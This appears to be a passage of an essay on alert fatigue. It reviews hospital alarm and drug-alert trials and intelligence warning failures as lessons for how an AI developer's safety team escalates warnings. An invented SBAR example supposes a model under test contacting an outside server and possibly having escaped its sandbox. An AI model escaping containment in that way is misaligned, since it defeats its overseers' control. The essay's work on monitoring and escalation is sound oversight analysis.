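This count of studies does not measure how much harm the alerts did. A small pilot counts as much as a large trial, and Shaw and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies. Only seven of the 67 studies were randomized trials, and 21 were pilots.

Hospitals bought the same devices to catch deterioration early, and 33 of the 39 studies that looked at early recognition reported a benefit, while none reported harm. In one study, patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, received antibiotics after an average of about 10 hours with continuous monitoring, compared with 17 hours without it. A hospital that judged the devices only by nurses' complaints would have missed this benefit.

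In the studies that reported better experiences with alerts, hospitals had usually adjusted the system, for example by requiring an abnormal reading to persist before it set off an alarm. AI developers that monitor every token their models produce face a similar choice. More monitoring will probably catch some problems earlier, but it will burden the people who answer the alerts unless someone also decides which readings should trigger a page.

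### No safe number

The records make a gradual decline in response more likely than a sudden collapse. People tend to respond less, or more slowly, as warnings increase, especially when the warnings repeat or need no action. It is uncertain how much of this the warnings cause, because workload and illness also vary with the number of alarms. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* says that evidence for the exact correlation between alarm load and fatigue "is lacking."

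No study identifies a number below which warnings are safe. Ancker and colleagues modeled response as falling by the same proportion with each extra reminder, so their model could not have revealed a safe level. Bonafide and colleagues grouped their counts into wide bands, the lowest of which covered 0 to 29 alarms.

The results also show why an alarm limit set for one unit would not suit another. By the model's estimates, intensive care nurses responded in 5.3 minutes when a child had set off 30 to 79 useless alarms in two hours, while ward nurses took 7.7 minutes when a child had set off fewer than 30. The intensive care nurses usually had one or two patients each and the ward nurses two to four, and more of the intensive care alarms were worth answering.

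A company can look for the decline among its on-call engineers, who get enough pages for a pattern to show. An executive who gets six warnings a year gets too few to show one. The safety team could instead use the test from the public health trial and ask her, a week after a warning, what it was about.

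## Hospital trials that changed which alerts were sent and how

On a busy ward, alarms and delays can rise together even if neither causes the other, so hospitals get better evidence when they change the alerts and see what happens. The strongest method is a randomized trial, which assigns the new alerts by chance so that the groups should otherwise be similar. Many hospitals have only compared results before and after a change, or compared one hospital with another, and those comparisons can mislead.

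### Severity tiers

A *severity tier* is a class of warning with its own route, speed and required response. In *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) compared 71,350 alerts at two academic medical centers over a year. Both centers used the same service to check for dangerous drug combinations. One displayed every alert the same way, while the other sorted alerts into severity tiers and stopped doctors from ordering the most dangerous combinations.

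Doctors accepted 100 percent of the most severe alerts at the tiered hospital and 34 percent at the other, but the 100 percent figure is weak evidence about attention because the software gave them no choice. They accepted 29 percent of middle-tier alerts at the tiered hospital and 10 percent at the other, which is a more informative comparison. However, the hospitals were not randomly assigned, and their staff and patients may have differed in other ways.

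Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston provides a second comparison because it weakened the distinctions between its alert tiers. Its old software blocked the most severe drug combinations, required a reason for overriding medium alerts, and showed the mildest alerts as text that did not interrupt the doctor. In 2015 the hospital moved to commercial software in which every alert interrupted the doctor, who could override any of them. Only color, icon and label distinguished the tiers. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) measured the results in the hospital's outpatient clinics.

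| | Old software | New software | After hiding the mildest alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptive interaction alerts per 100 orders | 2 | 11 | about 5 |
| Medication alerts of all kinds per 100 orders | 9 | 36 | 28 |
| Most severe interaction alerts accepted | 100% (blocked) | 8.4% | 12.7% |
| Medium interaction alerts accepted | 29.3% | 7.5% | 9.2% |

The new software warned about many more drug combinations, including trivial ones, so doctors were probably right to override some of the extra alerts. But they also accepted a smaller share of alerts about combinations the old software had also flagged. For the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with the blood thinner warfarin, acceptance fell from 32 to 18 percent.

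Nine months after the switch, the hospital hid the mildest alerts. This halved the number of interaction alerts, but acceptance of the others rose by only two to four percentage points. Wright and colleagues concluded that the number of alerts could not fully explain the original drop in acceptance. Their test is weaker than it looks because doctors still saw nearly three times as many interaction alerts as with the old software, and medication alerts of all kinds fell by only a fifth. Doctors who had stopped trusting the alerts may also not have noticed the improvement.

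Timing may matter too. The old software raised an alert as soon as a doctor chose a drug. The new software held all the alerts until she signed her orders, then let her dismiss them with one click. By then she had done most of the work of prescribing. An executive may similarly be easier to persuade before her company announces a launch date than at the final approval meeting.

In the models of competing teams, "urgent" labels lost their value because senders overused them. In Boston, a drug database assigned the labels, and doctors still overrode about nine in ten of the most severe alerts. Labels for different levels of severity probably need to have different consequences. If an executive receives critical and routine warnings in the same inbox and can dismiss them the same way, she may soon treat them alike.

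Someone also has to decide which warnings belong in which tier. According to Wright and colleagues, specialists agree about the most and least dangerous drug combinations but not about many in between. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports no clear consensus even on what to call the classes. One expert on its panel argued that an interaction should count as more severe if the doctor has an easy alternative. This fits the rule for when to escalate, which justifies acting on a smaller risk when the response is easier. A safety team could likewise rank a moderate problem higher if the executive can fix it in five minutes.

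### Alerts that block the action

A *hard stop* is an alert that the reader cannot dismiss. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe their team's randomized trial of an alert that was nearly a hard stop. It warned against ordering warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take warfarin. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians went ahead anyway.

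The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians to either the new alert or the usual phone calls. The alert blocked the order and described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need." A clinician with a good reason could phone the pharmacy, or say in the alert window that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

After 57 percent of the 194 alerts shown, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the control group, the software recorded 148 alerts without showing them, and clinicians did not reorder the drug in that time after 13.5 percent of these. The ten-minute limit may exaggerate this large difference, since a pharmacist's call could have changed a clinician's mind later. The alert's effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but it was still present at the end.

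The alert also delayed treatment. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. According to Penn Medicine, none of them was harmed, but the university's ethics board ended the trial after six months. The board had initially questioned whether withholding such an obviously useful alert from the control group was ethical.

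The four patients were among only 52 whose prescriptions set off the alert, or about one in 13. Strom and Schinnar note that nobody had reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many bled. The alert may therefore have prevented more harm than it caused, but the board could observe only the delays.

A hard stop is safest where waiting does little damage. If software pauses a test of an AI model, the company usually loses only some computing time. But if it also stops an engineer from installing a security fix, the delay could be dangerous, so the company would need somebody who could approve exceptions at any hour. Even that might not be enough, because clinicians in Philadelphia had two ways around the hard stop and four patients still went without a drug they needed.

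A Chinese hospital was more selective about which actions its software blocked. Metformin, a diabetes drug, can build up to dangerous levels if the dye used in some scans damages the kidneys. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Application of digital and intelligent intervention in medication errors of metformin*, describe software that warned doctors when they ordered such a scan but let them proceed, because the hospital did not want to hold up special cases. The software did block nurses from giving metformin in the 48 hours after the scan, unless someone recorded a reason.

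The share of scanned patients who wrongly took metformin fell from 2.36 percent to 0.32 percent. The hospital had also introduced training, inspections, bedside signs and instruction cards, so the block may not account for most of the drop. Zhao and colleagues also did not count patients who missed metformin they needed. Still, the hospital had a sensible reason to block metformin but not the scan, since a dose of metformin can usually wait longer than an urgent scan.

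### Kidney alerts without a clear action

Doctors often miss acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, because it has no symptoms at first. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether alerting doctors to it would help. Software at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island identified 6,030 patients from their blood tests and randomly assigned each to an alert or to usual care.

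In the alert group, a message appeared whenever someone who could write orders opened the patient's record. After agreeing or disagreeing with the diagnosis, that person did not see the message again for 48 hours. The message linked to a menu of low-risk tests but did not recommend a treatment, since doctors have no proven way of limiting the injury. In the control group, the software logged the alerts without displaying them.

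Within 14 days, 21.3 percent of patients with alerts had got worse, started dialysis or died, compared with 20.9 percent of the others. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a 20 percent reduction, but the margin of error rules out any reduction larger than about 7 percent.

Clinicians recorded the diagnosis for 70 percent of patients in the alert group and 63 percent in the control group, and they ordered more tests and intravenous fluids for the alert group. The alert would have looked like a modest success if Wilson and colleagues had measured only what clinicians did.

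An AI developer would often have to settle for measuring whether engineers follow its alerts, because it could not easily measure whether following them prevents incidents. Wilson and colleagues calculated that they needed 2,512 patients in each group to detect a fall from 24.5 to 19.6 percent in a fairly common outcome. A company with a handful of serious incidents a year cannot run a trial of that size.

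### Deaths at the non-teaching hospitals

Two of the six hospitals did not train doctors. At those two, 15.6 percent of patients with alerts died within 14 days (59 of 379), compared with 8.6 percent of patients without alerts (33 of 386). At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died in the alert group, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare the hospitals, but they divided them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Six hospitals form 15 possible pairs, so the worst pair will often look bad by luck. A test of whether the alert's effect on deaths varied among the six hospitals was borderline, since variation that large would occur about one time in 20 even if the alert had the same effect everywhere. The extra tests and treatments did not seem to account for the deaths either.

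However, the gap between the two kinds of hospital was too wide to dismiss. Staff at smaller hospitals might, for instance, be more likely to overreact to an alert that gives no advice, though the trial did not test this. Other researchers would have to find the same pattern before anyone could conclude that the alerts caused deaths.

The trial's safeguards were poorly suited to finding such a problem. An outside board checked the results four times, but only for all the hospitals combined. The ethics boards had also waived the requirement for patients' consent, partly because they thought the alert was unlikely to affect anyone's welfare. An AI developer that introduces an alert across several teams should look at each team's results separately, especially for the teams with the fewest experts to consult.

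*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten nonrandomized trials of kidney alerts, seven of which reported better results for patients. The three randomized trials, which were more rigorous, suggested less benefit and possibly some harm. In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with fewer deaths but were associated with a lower risk of the injury getting worse.

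### Sepsis alerts that required an answer

Before-and-after studies of sepsis alerts have often reported large falls in deaths. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, explain how this can happen even if the alerts save nobody. Suppose doctors recognize 100 cases of sepsis and 20 of those patients die. An alert then finds another 100 mild cases, of which 2 die. The death rate among known cases falls from 20 to 11 percent, although the same 22 people would have died without the alert. An AI developer could similarly mistake a fall in the average severity of incidents for an improvement if a new monitor picked up many trivial ones.

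Arabi and colleagues avoided this problem by counting deaths among all patients on the wards, whether or not they had sepsis. They ran a *stepped-wedge* trial on 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals. At first the software generated alerts on every ward but hid them. It then showed them on five more wards at a time, in random order, usually every two months, until every ward had them.

The alert went off when a patient had two of three signs within 12 hours: low blood pressure, fast breathing and reduced alertness. The nurse then had to tell a doctor and record that the doctor had received the message. The doctor had to examine the patient and record whether the patient seemed to have sepsis. If the doctor chose "remind me later," the alert came back the next time she opened the patient's record. The nurse in charge of the ward also got an audible notification on a mobile device. Managers could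 see how often and how quickly staff on each ward responded, and received reports every two weeks.

Critical Care Reviews summarizes the results for 60,055 admissions between October 2019 and July 2021. In the raw figures, 3.2 percent of patients on wards with visible alerts died in the hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1 percent on wards without them. After the researchers adjusted for differences between wards and periods, the risk of death was 15 percent lower with the alerts.

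The adjustment matters so much because the alerts began during the pandemic. Most patients without alerts came early in the trial, and most with them came later, when COVID-19 was more common. In the alert group, 11.8 percent had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2 percent of the others. Adjusting for time was therefore reasonable, and the researchers had planned their analysis in advance. But the whole estimated benefit depends on how well a statistical model separated the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic.

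Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* argues that hospitals should not change their practice based on this evidence. It also objects to counting only in-hospital deaths, because a patient who went home and died a week later would count as a survivor.

Even after adjustment, patients on wards with alerts were more likely to start dialysis, need emergency resuscitation or catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on. They were less likely to need drugs to support their blood pressure. This could mean that earlier treatment helped some patients while others got treatment they did not need.

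### Why the two trials might differ

The kidney trial is better evidence about its alert than the sepsis trial is about its own, because patients with and without the kidney alert were in the hospital at the same time. Its main weakness is that the same clinicians treated both groups and could have applied what they learned from the alerts to everyone, which would have hidden some of the benefit. The apparent difference between the trials may also come from the sepsis trial's adjustments, since neither trial found a benefit in the raw figures.

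If the difference is real, it is most likely because doctors can treat sepsis. Giving antibiotics and fluids early can save lives. An alert for kidney injury with no known remedy may prevent almost no harm, however accurate it is.

The sepsis alert also made particular people responsible for answering. On wards with visible alerts, nurses acknowledged 73 percent of them and doctors 72 percent. The kidney alert went to everyone with authority to write orders who opened the patient's record, so no particular person was responsible for answering it. The Saudi hospitals also added training and regular feedback for managers, and the trial cannot separate the effects of these measures from the alert's.

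A later trial by the kidney researchers is a closer comparison because it studied the same condition. This time the alerts identified patients taking drugs that could make the injury worse, so doctors had something specific to stop. Zoler (2022) reported in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* that the trial had more than 5,000 participants. Doctors stopped significantly more of the drugs, but only a subgroup of patients had better outcomes. The subgroup result calls for the same caution as the result on deaths at the non-teaching hospitals.

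For a safety team, "the model has behaved strangely in three tests" resembles the first kidney alert, and "revoke the model's access to the payment system" resembles the second. If the team cannot think of anything useful for the executive to do, it could instead send the warning to researchers who can investigate.

### Taking alarms away

Hospitals can also send fewer alerts by removing the least useful ones. Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore switched off its intermediate-severity drug interaction alerts in January 2014 and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of drug orders that set off any alert fell from 25.6 to 16.0 percent, and the share of alerts accepted rose from 5.3 to 7.4 percent.

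Among orders that set off a single alert, clinicians accepted 398 of 19,217 interaction alerts (2.1 percent) before the change and 175 of 4,461 (3.9 percent) afterwards. This rise may not show that alert fatigue eased, because the earlier rate combines severe and intermediate alerts, which the researchers could not separate. If clinicians had already been accepting 3.9 percent of severe alerts and about 1.5 percent of intermediate ones, dropping the intermediate alerts would have produced the same rise without anyone paying more attention.

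Clinicians were also no more likely to accept other kinds of alert. They accepted 7.7 percent of warnings about duplicate drugs before and after the change, and acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21 to 18 percent.

On the same assumption, the intermediate alerts had been leading clinicians to cancel about 220 orders in five months. Nobody knows how many of those cancellations protected a patient. Even an overridden alert might have led a doctor to watch the patient more closely. The researchers did not measure harm to patients, and neither did Wright and colleagues when the Boston hospital hid its mildest alerts, so neither study shows that removing the alerts was safe.

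Staff can often prevent false alarms from bedside monitors without missing any true ones. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which nurses replaced the electrodes on patients' skin every day. Alarms fell by nearly half in two units, but the number of critical alarms did not change.

Yousefinya and colleagues tested a broader program in an intensive care unit in southern Iran. They taught nurses to prepare patients' skin properly, adjust alarm limits and set short delays so that brief changes would not set off an alarm. Two researchers watched the unit for 100 hours before the training and 100 hours after. False alarms fell from 552 to 255, and the share of alarms that got an effective response rose from 39 to 47 percent.

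The number of effective responses fell from 270 to 245 because there were fewer alarms. True alarms, including a few technical ones, rose from 142 to 267, so at least 22 of them in the second period got no effective response. The training is unlikely to have caused this rise. The unit may have had sicker patients in the second period, which makes the two periods hard to compare. The researchers did not measure what happened to the patients.

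In *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) report fewer adverse outcomes after recovery room staff at a Chinese hospital set alarm limits around each patient's own average readings, delayed some alarms by a few seconds and agreed on how quickly to answer each class of alarm. But these outcomes concerned how staff managed alarms, so the decrease does not necessarily mean fewer injuries. The hospital also made many other changes at the same time, and the study had no comparison group.

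A hospital can check whether removing an alarm is safe by hiding it from staff, recording when it would have sounded, and following what happens to those patients. The control groups in the kidney and sepsis trials had silent alerts of this kind. A safety team that raises its threshold can likewise track what happens with the concerns it no longer sends to the executive. If it removes the alert for a random half of its cases, it can also compare the two halves, although rare disasters would still be hard to detect.

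### A standard form for the message

Nurses who phone a doctor about a patient often use a format called SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation). They explain what is happening, what led up to it, what they think it means and what they want the doctor to do. The kidney alert described the situation well but included almost no recommendation.

The table shows how the engineer might use SBAR for her 3 a.m. call. The message is an invented illustration.

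| Part | What the engineer tells the executive |
|---|---|
| Situation | At 2:50 a monitor reported that a model under test had contacted an outside server. I have stopped that test. Six other runs of the same model are still going. |
| Background | The test has no internet connection. We had four alerts like this last month, all from a badly configured tool. Nobody has changed the tool since we fixed it. |
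| Assessment | I put the chance that the model has escaped at 2 to 15 percent. I should know by 6:00, when I have been through the server logs. |
| Recommendation | Halt the other six runs until then. That costs about $40,000. If the model has escaped, waiting until morning could cost $1 million more. Please decide by 3:20. If you can't, I will call your deputy. |

The engineer can read this aloud in about a minute. It includes the earlier false alarms and the reason they may not explain this alert. The executive can also check the recommendation. Now that she is awake, the alert has already taken most of the attention it will need, so halting the runs is worthwhile if the chance of an escape is above 4 percent, which is near the bottom of the engineer's range. If she thinks the chance is closer to 2 percent, she can refuse, and both of them will know that they disagree about that probability.

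SBAR puts the recommendation last, which works on the phone because the listener usually hears the whole message. It may work less well in writing, because a reader may stop at the title, as some of the Australian doctors did. In a text message, the engineer should probably start with "Decision needed by 3:20: halt six runs."

The format also has no step for the listener, unlike I-PASS, which doctors use to hand over patients at the end of a shift. In I-PASS, the outgoing doctor states how ill the patient is, summarizes the case, lists what needs doing and explains what to do if things go wrong. The doctor taking over then repeats the main points in her own words.

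The executive could do this in one sentence: "I'm halting all six runs until 6:00, and you'll call me when you've read the logs." If she has misunderstood, the engineer can correct her at once. If she rejects the recommendation, her summary can go into the log as evidence that she understood the warning and overruled it. Clicking an "acknowledge" button is weaker evidence, because she can do it without reading the warning.

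## Inquiries into intelligence warnings that failed

The executive's own words in a log can show that she understood a warning and overruled it. To learn whether leaders did the same before surprise attacks, official inquiries have had to rely on old memos and the memories of people with reputations to protect. Their findings are still useful because presidents and chiefs of staff, like the executive, hear about any one danger only occasionally and can lose a lot by acting on a false alarm.

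### Pearl Harbor

On December 7, 1941, Japanese aircraft attacked the US fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. Washington had sent the fleet's commander, Husband Kimmel, a "war warning" on November 27, but the message named the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo as likely targets. The same day, the army's commander in Hawaii, Walter Short, received a message that hostile action was possible at any moment. The message left the choice of precautions to him, provided he did not alarm civilians.

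General Short prepared for sabotage by having aircraft parked close together so that guards could watch them, which also made them easy to bomb. He reported to Washington that he had taken steps against sabotage, and nobody there corrected him. Having recipients repeat a warning back helps only if the sender checks their replies.

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave the standard account in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She called the evidence of the coming attack "signals" and the irrelevant or misleading reports around it "noise." American officials had plenty of signals but had trouble picking them out among reports that pointed to Southeast Asia or the Soviet Union. Forces in Hawaii had also gone on alert in 1940 and again in 1941 without an attack, so another warning seemed less remarkable.

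*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* presents a mathematical model of when an analyst should warn, and finds that the Japanese fleet's radio silence before the attack on Pearl Harbor carried considerable information. American listeners had lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers before, when the ships were in home waters, and assumed they were there again. Suppose an analyst had put the chance that a fleet was heading for Hawaii at 2 percent, and thought silence was five times as likely if it was than if it wasn't. The silence should then have raised her estimate to about 9 percent, which might have been enough to justify spreading out the aircraft there, a precaution with few drawbacks.

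The economist Thomas Schelling, who was less concerned with noise, argued in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book that the government was expecting trouble but "just expected wrong" (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). Officials had concentrated on the obvious Japanese moves and failed to hedge against the one Japan made. If Schelling was right, asking someone to plan for an unlikely attack would have helped more than sending officials fewer irrelevant reports.

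### The 1973 war

In the spring of 1973, Israel received reports that Egypt was about to attack. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely, but the army raised its readiness and called up some reservists. The precautions were expensive and no attack came, so Zeira seemed to have been right.

Warnings resumed in the autumn. King Hussein of Jordan told Prime Minister Golda Meir in late September that Syria's army was in position to attack. In early October, a young intelligence officer in southern Israel wrote two papers arguing that an Egyptian military exercise was cover for an invasion, but his superior did not pass the argument on. Before dawn on October 6, Meir's government learned from an Egyptian source that war would start that day. Egypt and Syria attacked at about 2 p.m., and more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

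The source's warning was clear but late. Israel relied on reservists and had planned on about two days' notice. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) uses this war and Pearl Harbor to argue against plans that depend on an unmistakable warning. By the time the evidence is conclusive, the reader may have too little time to act on it.

Meir's government set up the Agranat Commission less than a month after the 1973 Yom Kippur War ended. The commission blamed the intelligence failure more on a fixed belief, known as "the conception," than on the number of reports. Israeli intelligence assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had the weapons to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt, so it interpreted troop movements as exercises.

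The arithmetic from Pearl Harbor shows why such a belief is hard to shift. An analyst who puts the chance of attack at 2 percent, then gets evidence five times as likely before an attack as at other times, would raise the estimate to 9 percent. An analyst who starts at 0.1 percent would raise it only to 0.5 percent. If each new sign also has an innocent explanation that fits the belief, even a long series of reports may change little. The remedy is to question the belief directly, for instance by asking what Egypt could achieve without the weapons it lacked.

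### Summer 2001

On September 11, 2001, al Qaeda, the terrorist group led by Osama bin Laden, killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States with hijacked aircraft. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the official 9/11 Commission report, gives a rough count of the warnings President George W. Bush received. Between January 20 and September 10, more than 40 articles in the CIA's daily brief to the president concerned bin Laden. Each brief contained six to eight short articles. If Bush received six briefs a week, he got between 1,200 and 1,600 articles in that time, and about 3 percent were about bin Laden.

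Reports of coming attacks surged in June and July 2001, under headings such as "Bin Ladin Planning High-Profile Attacks." Most concerned targets overseas, where the U.S. government closed its embassy in Yemen, moved ships out of port in Bahrain and worked with about 20 countries to disrupt al Qaeda cells. Officials particularly feared an attack on July 4, and they kept the alert in place after the day passed without one.

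President Bush had asked several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. The CIA responded in his daily brief on August 6, 2001, with an article called "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US." It was the brief's 36th item that year on bin Laden or al Qaeda, and the first about a possible attack in the United States. Two of the analysts involved saw it as a chance to explain that the danger was current and serious.

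Most of the article was background from 1997 to 1999. It also mentioned recent surveillance of federal buildings in New York, activity consistent with preparations for hijackings, and a call to a US embassy about a planned attack with explosives. The analysts did not estimate how likely an attack was or recommend a response. US intelligence agencies generally leave recommendations to policy officials, so someone else would have had to decide how to respond.

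Bush told the commission that he read the article as historical. He found it heartening that the FBI was running about 70 related investigations. The analysts may have included that number to show how serious the threat was, but a reader could as easily conclude that the FBI was dealing with it. The commission found no sign that Bush and his top advisers discussed a possible attack in the United States again before September 11.

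The next day's version for a wider group of officials had the same title but left out the hijackings, the surveillance, the embassy call and the FBI investigations. Domestic agencies had also received little guidance. Officials from several of them heard about the threat at a meeting on July 5, and those present recalled being told not to pass the information on. An immigration service representative asked for a summary she could share with field offices and never got one. The 9/11 Commission concluded that agencies working overseas had a "playbook" for such threats, while domestic agencies had no plan and nobody told them to make one.

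The sepsis alert and the first kidney alert differed in a similar way, though the overseas warnings were also more specific. A general warning is easier to use if the reader has already decided how to respond to one.

At a lower level, a priority label delayed the search for an al Qaeda associate. In late August 2001, an FBI analyst learned that Khalid al Mihdhar had entered the United States in July. She asked the New York office to find him and wrote in an email that she wanted the search to start as soon as possible. But she marked the formal request, sent on August 28, as "Routine," which gave the office 30 days to respond. Mihdhar took part in the September 11 hijackings 14 days later.

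### October 7, 2023

Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel on October 7, 2023, and killed about 1,200 people. Israel had learned of an early version of the invasion plan in 2018, and in May 2022 it obtained a detailed 40-page version that the army called "Jericho Wall." The attack followed that document almost exactly, according to Hanauer and Connell's 2024 study for a US defense research institute, *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*.

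Senior Israeli officers discussed the Hamas plan. In July 2022, the intelligence officer of the division guarding Gaza presented it as the gravest threat that Israeli forces faced in defending the country. The same month, the head of the operations division ordered preparations for a war based on the plan, but the Israeli news site Ynet reports in *'Jericho Wall'* that no action followed. Most senior officers thought the plan described forces that Hamas hoped to build. Ynet also reports that a regional command document from November, about 60 pages long, covered a large above-ground assault in one page and called it a "raid."

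Hamas's attack plan did not reach some of the people who most needed it. Nobody told Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, about it until two weeks into the war, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*. Other senior officers read the detailed version without learning that Israel had found the core of it in 2018, so they took it for a new document rather than a project Hamas had been developing for years. People familiar with the inquiry told Ynet that commanders might have asked for more troops at the border if they had known this history.

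Soldiers who watched the Gaza border fence reported near-daily drills by elite Hamas fighters, including practice attacks on mock villages. In July 2023, a noncommissioned officer in signals intelligence, known as "V.," wrote that Hamas was training for "a plan designed to start a war." A lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded "imaginary." A source also warned Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, of an attack in the week after Yom Kippur. Managers there expected more evidence if an attack was really near, and did not pass the report up.

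About six hours before the attack, Israeli intelligence learned that several dozen Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards in their phones. Halevi and other officials discussed this by phone during the night. Hamas had activated such cards during earlier exercises, so the officials decided this was probably another one and left the border forces as they were.

The officials faced a problem close to the engineer's at three in the morning. They may have been right that an exercise was more likely. But if a night of extra readiness costs a hundredth of the damage it would avert, even a 2 percent chance of an attack justifies it. Halevi had never heard of "Jericho Wall," so he had less reason to fear an invasion on that scale. This affected both his estimate of the probability and his sense of the stakes.

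A panel led by retired general Sami Turgeman later reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries. According to the official summary, quoted in JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*, the intelligence "could and should have led to an alert" if analysts had handled it properly.

### Which kind of failure?

The table sorts the evidence by the three ways a warning fails. Every case includes more than one.

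| Case | Did not reach someone who could act | Crowded out | Overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor | Washington did not send Hawaii a decoded Japanese request for the positions of ships in the harbor | Signs of an attack on Hawaii lay among many reports pointing elsewhere | Little evidence |
| 1973 | A superior held back the young officer's argument | Little evidence | Intelligence chiefs judged war unlikely despite several warnings |
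| 2001 | Agencies did not share what they knew about Mihdhar | Possibly the August 6 article, the 36th on its subject | Disputed |
| 2023 | The chief of staff did not know the invasion plan | Gaza competed for attention with Iran, Lebanon and the West Bank | Officers rejected V.'s warning and explained away the SIM cards |

Whether a warning was overruled or never arrived depends on which decision-maker one considers. The lieutenant colonel overruled V., so the warning never reached the chief of staff. A second channel that bypassed a reluctant manager might have got it through.

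Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor attributes the failure mainly to other information crowding out the important warnings. Kimmel's defenders have stressed what Washington withheld from him, which would make it a failure to pass warnings on. Both explanations can be true, because officials in Washington may have failed to forward the decoded Japanese request because they had so many other decoded messages.

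The August 6 article does not fit well in any of the columns. Bush read it and did not reject it, but he did not see it as calling for action. According to the National Security Archive (2004), Bush's national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, insisted that it was not a real warning, while several members of the commission seemed to disagree. If Rice was right, the analysts failed to convey the warning they intended. Such a reader needs a clearer message, and having fewer warnings to read might not help.

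Thomas Pickard, the acting head of the FBI, said Attorney General John Ashcroft told him he no longer wanted to hear about the threats. Ashcroft denies saying this, and the 9/11 Commission could not determine whether he did. If Pickard's account is correct, Ashcroft may have been tired of repeated warnings, or he may have considered and dismissed them.

Hanauer and Connell mainly blame the failure to anticipate the 2023 attack on leaders who would not accept what analysts and border observers told them. They describe many junior staff raising the alarm, but in testimony reported by Ynet, only two or three junior officers in military intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. The accounts may differ because many soldiers reported drills but few concluded that an invasion was coming. Critical information also failed to reach the top, according to All Israel News, which reports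 that the Turgeman panel criticized earlier inquiries for not examining how this happened.

Too many warnings about the same danger were probably a major cause of failure only at Pearl Harbor, and perhaps in 2001. In 1973 and 2023, limiting such warnings might have made things worse, because the junior officers who turned out to be right would have had the weakest claim to have theirs included.

### Are such failures inevitable?

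The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that organizational reform cannot prevent intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, judgments are uncertain, and reforms decay. He placed most of the blame on the psychology of leaders, who he said often dismiss correct estimates.

The usual remedies also create new problems. If analysts report the worst case every time, they will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and leaders will discount the next warning. If an organization appoints a devil's advocate, leaders may come to regard that person's objections as a formality. Betts also notes that leaders have too little time for some remedies to be practical. For example, an executive who can read ten warnings a quarter cannot read three competing analyses of each.

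Later events support parts of this argument. After 1973, Israeli military intelligence created a unit to challenge its own assessments. Weeks before the 2023 attack, the army set up "red teams" to question the prevailing view that Hamas did not want a war, and the teams largely agreed with that view. In *50 years and one day*, Milshtein (2026) argues that Israel repeated many of the patterns of 1973, including groupthink and contempt for the enemy, despite having studied them for decades.

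In 2011, the United States abolished one of its own safeguards, the post of national intelligence officer for warning, on the grounds that every analyst was responsible for warning. Hanauer and Connell object that analysts get little or no training for this. The Australian doctors described the same difficulty with alerts sent to a whole team.

Hanauer and Connell think Israel's failures were at least partly correctable. Its intelligence agencies distributed reports informally, had no formal place for dissent, and gave too little weight to the views of junior staff, especially women. In *Heed the warning*, a paper for NATO's defense college, Ikani (2026) argues that warning can partly succeed. Often some stages of the process work while others fail, so an organization can find and fix the weak ones. Ikani's proposals include quick reviews after each crisis and response plans prepared in advance.

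Betts's argument is strongest against reforms that lower the threshold for warning, because those reduce misses while adding false alarms. But several of the faults in these cases had remedies that didn't require lowering it. Someone could have told a new chief of staff about the enemy's invasion plan without raising a false alarm. The FBI analyst could have chosen a label that matched her email. Agencies could have agreed in advance what to do about a vague domestic threat.

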